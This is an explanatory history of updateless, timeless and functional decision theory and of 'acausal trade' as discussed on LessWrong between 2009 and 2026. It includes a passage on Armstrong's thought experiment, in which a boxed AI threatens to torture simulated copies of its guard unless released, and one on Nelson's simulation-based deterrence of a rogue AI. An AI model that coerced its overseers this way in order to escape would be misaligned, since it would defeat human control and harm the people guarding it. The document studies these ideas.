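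Drescher had described a similar case in *Good and Real*, and he praised Nesov's version as simpler and more dramatic. Both argued for keeping the coin's original odds when deciding. Drescher noted that this is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe, because somebody then receives the $10,000.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Dai proposed a theory under which agents pay. It later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). He described an agent as a program *S* whose input *X* contains all its memories and sensory data, and whose output *Y* is its decision. *S* also has a list of programs representing the worlds it cares about, and a utility for each way they might run. When *S* receives *X*, it still considers the worlds that *X* seems to rule out. For each possible *Y*, it works out how all the programs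 would run if *S* returned *Y* for input *X*, and it picks the *Y* with the best expected result.

Dai wrote out the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and each result of the toss has a weight of one half:

| | Balance if the toss is lost | Balance if the toss is won | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* pays when it loses | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| *S* refuses when it loses | $100 | $100 | $100 |

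The difference is the same $4,950 even after *S* learns that it has lost, because *S* never removes the winning branch from the calculation. Paying is better even if Omega is fallible, as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point, since $100 is 1% of $10,000.

An updateless agent still uses evidence. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, just as under ordinary updating. The answer it gives after seeing red doesn't affect its score in cases where the first ball was white, so it can leave those cases out. Updating and not updating lead to different choices only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something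 else, as it does when Omega predicts the agent.

The calculation also assumes that you are no more likely to meet an opposite Omega, which punishes people who pay, than the original one. And someone who cares only about what actually happens can fairly ask why they should give up $100 for the sake of a coin toss they know they have lost. UDT answers this by building concern for other possible worlds into the agent's preferences from the start, which opened the way to the idea of trade between possible worlds.

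### Who goes first

TDT and UDT were designed for a single agent facing a predictor with fixed rules. Bargaining entered the discussion in the comments on *Ingredients*, where Dai described a game that seemed to make timeless agents the losers. You submit an AI to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against one of Omega's AIs, which all follow TDT. They know the program you submitted. But when one of them plays, it can't tell whether it is facing your AI or another of Omega's, and the two are equally likely. The payoffs are the same as for the two copies:

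| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 each | You get 0, the other gets 6 |
| You defect | You get 6, the other gets 0 | 1 each |

Suppose you submit a causal AI, which always defects. One of Omega's AIs reasons that if it cooperates, a timeless opponent will cooperate and a causal one will defect, for an average of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, either opponent will defect too, and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your AI gets 6. If you submit a timeless AI instead, everyone cooperates and your AI gets 5. Even a timeless agent should therefore submit a causal AI. Dai took this as proof that TDT was not "reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent following it would sometimes prefer to run on a different theory.

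Omega's AIs cooperate only because they are likely enough to meet each other. If the chance of meeting a timeless opponent is *t*, cooperating is worth 5*t* to them and defecting is worth 1, so they stop cooperating once *t* falls below one in five.

Yudkowsky first answered that the game lay outside the problems TDT was meant for, in which your payoff depends on what you decide and not on the program you use to decide it. His second answer, which was more important for the later idea of trade, was that Omega's AIs might adopt a policy of defecting whenever you submit a causal player. You would then get 1 for submitting a causal player and 5 for a timeless one, so you would submit the timeless one.

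But you might foresee this policy and submit the causal player anyway, expecting Omega's AIs to back down because 2.5 is better than 1. Each side wants the other to treat its policy as given and adapt to it. In ordinary bargaining, it matters who commits first. Here nobody observes anyone else's move, so any order would have to be logical rather than temporal. Yudkowsky called "who acts first" in "timeless negotiations" an open problem, and compared the situation to throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

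He also considered whether a small group of similar reasoners could get away with defecting, since their choice would give others little evidence about what everyone else would do. But if every small group reasons this way, together they form one large group. He thought that AI designers in distant parts of reality who were having the same discussion might already be part of such a group.

### Drescher's objections

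Drescher proposed a theory in August 2009. He began with an agent that has seven possible actions, worth 1 to 7 points. It knows that it always picks the best action and that the seventh is worth 7. When it considers the sixth, it reasons that if it chose this action, the action would have to be worth at least 7, which contradicts the fact that it is worth 6. To consider an action it won't take, an agent has to set aside some of what it knows, and Drescher thought that decision theories differ in what they set aside. Under his "meta-circular" decision theory, the agent also chooses what to set aside, by asking which selection of facts would lead it to the best results. Yudkowsky objected that the agent needs a decision theory to judge what is "best", and that its conclusion may depend on which theory it starts with.

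Drescher soon gave up this proposal, but his objection to TDT held up better. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (February 2010), he criticized the theory's account of when one computation depends on another. Yudkowsky had told him that a computation depends on your decision if supposing a particular decision lets you infer something new about the computation's result. Drescher described a version of the transparent-boxes problem in which the predictor works out whether you would take one box if you saw the million and whether some very remote digit of pi is zero. It puts the million in the box if exactly one of these is true.

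You see the million. If you take one box, you can infer that the digit is not zero, and if you take both, you can infer that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on your choice. If you badly wanted the digit to be zero, you would have to take both boxes to make it zero, which is absurd.

Yudkowsky accepted the problem and suggested treating facts learned from physical observation differently from facts learned by mathematical reasoning. Drescher doubted that anyone could separate them. If a computer proves a theorem and you read the result on its screen, you have arguably learned it both ways. He thought that defining "depends" properly would amount to solving the whole problem of what would follow from acts we don't perform. He raised the same difficulty for UDT, where the person writing the world programs has to decide which computations count as the same. Readers had found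 the same problem in his own "would be-if" relation. TDT had narrowed the problem to a question about computations but solved it only for exact copies.

In April 2010 Drescher turned another difficulty, which Dai and others had already noticed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, into a problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and learn the forecast. It then treats the forecast as settled and takes both boxes. But even a weak predictor can work out that such an agent will do this, so it leaves out the million. An agent too limited to check the forecast could have taken one box and received the million. Any trade without contact requires the ability to work out what the other party will do, but this ability can also ruin the deal.

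### Functional decision theory

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented functional decision theory as the successor to TDT. An agent following it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejected their standard of success. He defended the usual two-boxer's position even for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, though he agreed that one-boxers mostly end up rich in it. In 2025 and 2026 there was still no agreement on whether the success of one-boxers shows that they choose rationally, and no accepted rule for what would be different if a function had a different output.

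## Trade between possible worlds and how it was named, 2009 to 2012

UDT takes account of worlds that the agent knows did not come about. Two months before Dai proposed the theory, Nesov suggested that agents in such worlds could trade with each other. He suggested this in the comments on Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a LessWrong post that the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 June 2009.

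### Two worlds that help each other

Dai's post was about a standard axiom of decision theory. According to the axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. C shouldn't affect the comparison, because A and C belong to different possible worlds and only one of them is real.

Dai thought the axiom failed when you don't know where you are within a single world. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. The first button immunizes whoever presses it with vaccine A, and the second with vaccine B. The third gives A to the original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press the third. Whether A is better than B in your room depends on what happens in the other room, so you can't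 value each room separately and take an average.

Nesov replied that the axiom fails for any kind of uncertainty, "as possible worlds can trade with each other". Two people in one world can affect each other physically, but he thought a connection between possible worlds needs a mind that can work out what happens in the other world.

When another commenter didn't believe this, Nesov gave an example. History forks, with equal chances, into a world where agent A develops or one where agent B develops. Each agent can produce some of what it values itself, or a larger amount of what the other values. Nesov used letters for the amounts, but if they are 1 and 3, each agent's expected value is ½ × 1 = 0.5 when both produce what they value themselves, and ½ × 3 = 1.5 when each produces what the other values. This is the same kind of trade as Bill and Rose's swap of caps, except that only one of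 the two traders will ever exist.

Someone objected that B gets no use out of goods produced in a world without B. Nesov answered that utility measures how well things go by B's standards and isn't located in any particular world. People who care what happens after their deaths already care about a world they are absent from. This persuaded the objector, who noticed that the example had stipulated B values what A makes. That stipulation limits who can trade, because an agent that cares only about its own world has nothing to gain.

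The first doubter had a better objection, that Nesov had described a Prisoner's Dilemma with the prisoners in different worlds and so needed a mechanism for cooperation that would also work in the ordinary dilemma. Everyone agrees that both players would do better by cooperating, "but that doesn't make it happen". Nesov had assumed that each agent could tell whether the other would keep to the deal, as Omega can in counterfactual mugging. His example therefore shows why agents with this ability would want to trade, but not how they could get it.

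### One compromise among all possible agents

Dai thought the idea had "fairly radical implications". Two agents in one world who know each other's source code could cooperate by adopting a common set of preferences. An agent could do the same with an agent in another possible world, if each had worked out that the other might exist. If agents repeated this step, or did it all at once, every sufficiently intelligent and reflective agent in every possible world would end up pursuing a single compromise among all their preferences.

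Nesov agreed, but added that the agents don't have to change what they want. You can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as two, or as one merged agent. LessWrong writers at the time called a superintelligent AI "friendly" if it pursued human values and "unfriendly" if it didn't. Nesov had also noticed that if a paperclip maximizer wiped out humanity, it might reflect that people could have built a friendly AI instead, which would have made some paperclips in exchange for similar consideration. The maximizer would therefore give part of its world to human values, and might even restore humanity from whatever information had survived.

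One commenter doubted that a paperclip maximizer would bother with human values, since they are a tiny, complicated target among a vast number of possible preferences. Nesov replied that preferences count roughly in proportion to the chance that someone would have launched an AI that held them. Human values would get a share because people had been trying to build a friendly AI and might have succeeded.

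Another commenter pointed out that the maximizer could look further back, to a time when humanity might never have evolved, and the other possibilities would outweigh human values again. Nesov answered that an agent has no reason to care about possible preferences as such, only about possible agents that would help it in return, and that from so far back it may be unable to identify anything specific enough to trade with. A friendly AI that people nearly built is easier to identify because it shares almost all of its history with the maximizer. This reasonably answers the charge that human values would get no special attention, but the size of humanity's share depends on the probabilities, and Nesov gave no method for calculating them.

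### How to divide the gains

Dai next asked what rule would turn the agents' preferences, resources and probabilities into a compromise. He also asked whether the rule would have to be uniquely fair or obvious, since the agents can't discuss it.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that a friendly AI had a 10% chance of being built and a paperclip maximizer had a 90% chance. Each would control its whole world, and the value that each places on an outcome is the square root of the share of resources devoted to its goals. Without a trade, their expected values are 0.10 and 0.90. Now suppose that the friendly AI would give up 20% of its world and the maximizer 1%:

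- Friendly AI: 0.1 × √0.80 + 0.9 × √0.01 ≈ 0.18.
- Paperclip maximizer: 0.9 × √0.99 + 0.1 × √0.20 ≈ 0.94.

Both gain because the first 1% of a world is worth much more to an agent that would otherwise have nothing there than the last 1% is to the agent that owns it. If both valued resources in direct proportion to the amount, the friendly AI would drop to 0.089 and the maximizer would rise to 0.911. The exchange would be zero-sum, so no other percentages could benefit both. Both can still gain if only one of them has diminishing returns. For example, a maximizer that wants paperclips without limit could rise to 0.911 while the friendly AI rises to 0.18.

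With square roots for both, they can do better still. The most efficient deals give the friendly AI the same share of the world whichever AI gets built, which is Dai's single compromise in miniature:

| Friendly AI's share of either world | Friendly AI's expected value | Maximizer's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.316 | 0.949 |
| 19% | 0.436 | 0.900 |

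A share of 1% gives the maximizer all the gain, and a share of 19% gives it all to the friendly AI. Any share in between leaves both better off than no deal. If each AI assumes the share that suits it best, they may fail to reach a deal even though both want one.

Nesov's only condition was that the overall deal should be better for everyone than the deals smaller groups could make among themselves. Dai compared this to the "core" in cooperative game theory, the set of outcomes that no player or group can improve on by acting alone. But in this example every share between 1% and 19% is in the core, so the condition doesn't determine a single share. Dai posted an introduction to cooperative game theory the following month.

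The figures also hold only if both AIs still reason from the original odds. Once the maximizer is running, it knows that nobody built the friendly AI. Giving away 1% then lowers the value of its actual world from 1 to 0.995 and gains it nothing in that world. Only an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging would go through with the deal.

### Nelson's deterrence idea

Nesov gave some of the credit to Rolf Nelson, who in 2007 had posted a proposal for deterring a rogue AI to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson imagined an AI that is about to destroy humanity so that it can use all of Earth's resources for a long calculation. He proposed that people publicly promise now that, if they manage to build a friendly AI instead, they will have it simulate the rogue AI that might have existed. They would switch the simulated AI off if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish its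 calculation if it spared them. A real rogue AI that read about this promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the simulated one.

Nelson assigned utilities to the rogue AI's options in an October 2007 draft on the blog where he later posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Sparing humanity gives the AI a utility of 0.999, whether or not its world is real. Destroying humanity gives it 1 in a real world and 0 in a simulation. If the AI has a probability *s* of being simulated, destroying humanity has an expected utility of 1 − *s*, so the AI does better by sparing people whenever *s* is more than 0.001. The philosopher Adam Elga had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 about a human villain, Dr. Evil, but was "not entirely comfortable" with it.

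Nelson thought his plan had a small but not negligible chance of working. His *Things that could go wrong* (2007) listed six ways it could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation, or its makers might have programmed it to assume it wasn't. A reader added that people might be unable to commit themselves to running the simulation once they were safe.

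Nelson's rogue AI gives in because it may be in the simulation, so even a causal decision theorist could agree with its reasoning. Nesov's paperclip maximizer knows that its world is real and that the friendly AI doesn't exist, but it cooperates anyway. His version therefore needs a more controversial decision theory, but it doesn't depend on fooling the AI. The trade could also appeal to an AI that doesn't count simulated paperclips as paperclips, since the friendly AI would make real ones in its own world.

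In June 2010, Nesov explicitly connected this kind of trade to his own puzzle. The unfriendly AI's concession corresponds to the $100, and what the friendly AI would have done in return corresponds to Omega's reward. He inferred that an unfriendly AI would be better than a disaster that left no AI, because it could be a "counterfactual trading partner" for friendly AIs in other possible worlds. He added that it was still far more important to ensure that a friendly AI was built instead of an unfriendly one.

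He later became less sure. When asked how traders would find each other among so many possible worlds, he had suggested that they could consider those worlds in bulk, much as people act without foreseeing every possible future in detail. He came to agree that the analogy was bad. He still considered trade across all possible worlds possible in theory, but no longer thought it was probably feasible and didn't see how anyone could use such arguments in practice.

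### Threats

An agent that can reward others based on predictions of their behavior can also punish them. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and LessWrong contributor, wrote two posts about threats in early 2010. In one, an AI confined to a computer threatens to create and torture millions of copies of its guard unless the guard lets it out. Like Nelson's rogue AI, the guard then has to wonder whether they are in a simulation.

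The other post set out a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. If she pays, she loses 10 and he gains 10. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. If she treats his threat as fixed, she pays. He can foresee this, so he makes the threat and never has to carry it out. If he instead has to treat her refusal to pay as fixed, he gains nothing by threatening her. The outcome depends on who adapts to whom, the question Yudkowsky had left open about "timeless negotiations". Neither of Armstrong's stories is about acausal trade, because the people in them are in contact. Traders in separate worlds would face the same question, but could not see who had committed first.

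In July 2010 a contributor called Roko posted an argument that a future friendly AI might punish people who had known about the dangers of AI and done too little to help. He reasoned that people who foresaw the punishment would try harder. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it. The argument requires people to predict a future AI's policy well enough for it to influence them, and Roko gave no good reason to think they can. Without that influence, the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone.

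That December, in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Nesov tried to distinguish blackmail from other bargaining. He thought the difference might involve a default that a blackmailer departs from only to pressure someone, but he didn't see clearly how to define that default. Without a definition, an agent that resolves to accept trades and ignore threats can't tell which offers to accept.

### Armstrong's separate rooms

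Armstrong's posts on acausal trade itself came later. Those in LessWrong's list of posts on the subject date from March 2015 to December 2019. He began a 2017 series by admitting he had never really understood the idea, and built a simple model to find out what it involved.

Armstrong's model has *N* rooms, and the agent in room *i* exists with probability *p*ᵢ. Each agent acts only in its own room, but it can accept a worse outcome by its own standards to produce a better one by the standards of agents elsewhere. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong set Dai's question aside by assuming that a fair deal gives each side an equal benefit.

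He found that most of the difficulties were practical. If some agents drop out of the network, the others have less to gain, so they contribute less too. He called this the "double decrease". An agent with unusual goals may find few partners, and some designers may deliberately build agents that refuse to trade. Trade might still happen if the number of possible agents were enormous, but each trader would have to rely on guesses about partners that, as far as it could tell, were imaginary.

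Armstrong also excluded deals made "before existence", in which an agent owes something to those it might have been. Nesov's original trade is a deal of this kind, because the maximizer knows that it was built and the friendly AI wasn't. Armstrong compared such deals to insurance against non-existence that is sold too late, and asked why an agent would accept one when it can no longer gain from it. Trade is easier to defend in his rooms, where the other agent may really exist, because an agent doesn't have to give anything up for a world it knows isn't real.

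Armstrong (2019), in *“Fully” acausal trade*, reserved the term "fully" acausal for cases where the parties can never interact. If you play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room, you can interact with the copy after you have both chosen, but you can't if the copy is in another universe. The distinction mattered to Armstrong because he was looking for ways to stop AIs from making such deals, and his method worked only between universes.

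### The names

"Acausal" came from Drescher's "acausal self-interest" of 2006, and "timeless" from Yudkowsky. Nesov wrote about trade between possible worlds in 2009 without using either word for it. Both were in use by early 2010, when a participant in the workshop on blackmail commented that they were "incredibly confused about acausal/timeless/counterfactual trade/blackmail". The participant treated these names as already familiar, so people had probably used them before, perhaps only in conversation. It isn't clear who coined "acausal trade".

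The term appeared in the title of a LessWrong post on 8 July 2011, *AI-Box Experiment: The Acausal Trade Argument*. On 12 March 2012 the LessWrong wiki gained an article called *Acausal trade*. Joshua Fox did most of the work on it, and Nesov was among the other editors. The article's definition covers agents that have no direct evidence of each other's existence. Unlike Drescher's cooperators, these agents don't have to be alike.

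The article's main example resembles Nesov's fork. One agent mostly needs time and the other mostly needs space, and each may be in a universe rich in what the other needs. An agent in that position can do more good by running the other's program than by pursuing its own goals. The article answers the worry that an agent could cheat at the last moment by pointing out that a good enough predictor would foresee this and refuse to cooperate.

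That reply works only if the agents can predict each other. The article suggests they could do this without knowing each other's design, because mutual cooperation is the best arrangement open to two powerful agents. If one could do better by defecting, so could the other, and both would end up worse off. This is Hofstadter's argument from symmetry. It applies to agents with different goals only if they still reason alike about whether to cooperate, so the article's argument still requires some similarity between them. When LessWrong reposted the article in 2020, one reader called it confusing and full of dubious assertions.

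In 2025 and 2026 some people still used "acausal trade" to mean literal trade. An April 2026 post on LessWrong proposed that each universe should produce the goods in which it has a comparative advantage. Contributors were still debating Nesov's hope that friendly AIs elsewhere might offer an unfriendly one something in return for sparing people. Sceptics asked why anyone would spend limited resources on humanity in particular.

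Others think that "coordination" describes the idea better than "trade". Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argued that norms that many distant civilizations could each work out independently matter more than particular bargains. He also argued that agents could reach agreement without simulating each other. If each simulates the other simulating it, neither simulation finishes, but each can write out a finite argument about the other. Agents can coordinate on a norm without working out how much a particular favour is worth, though agents that want different things would still have to arrive at the same norm.
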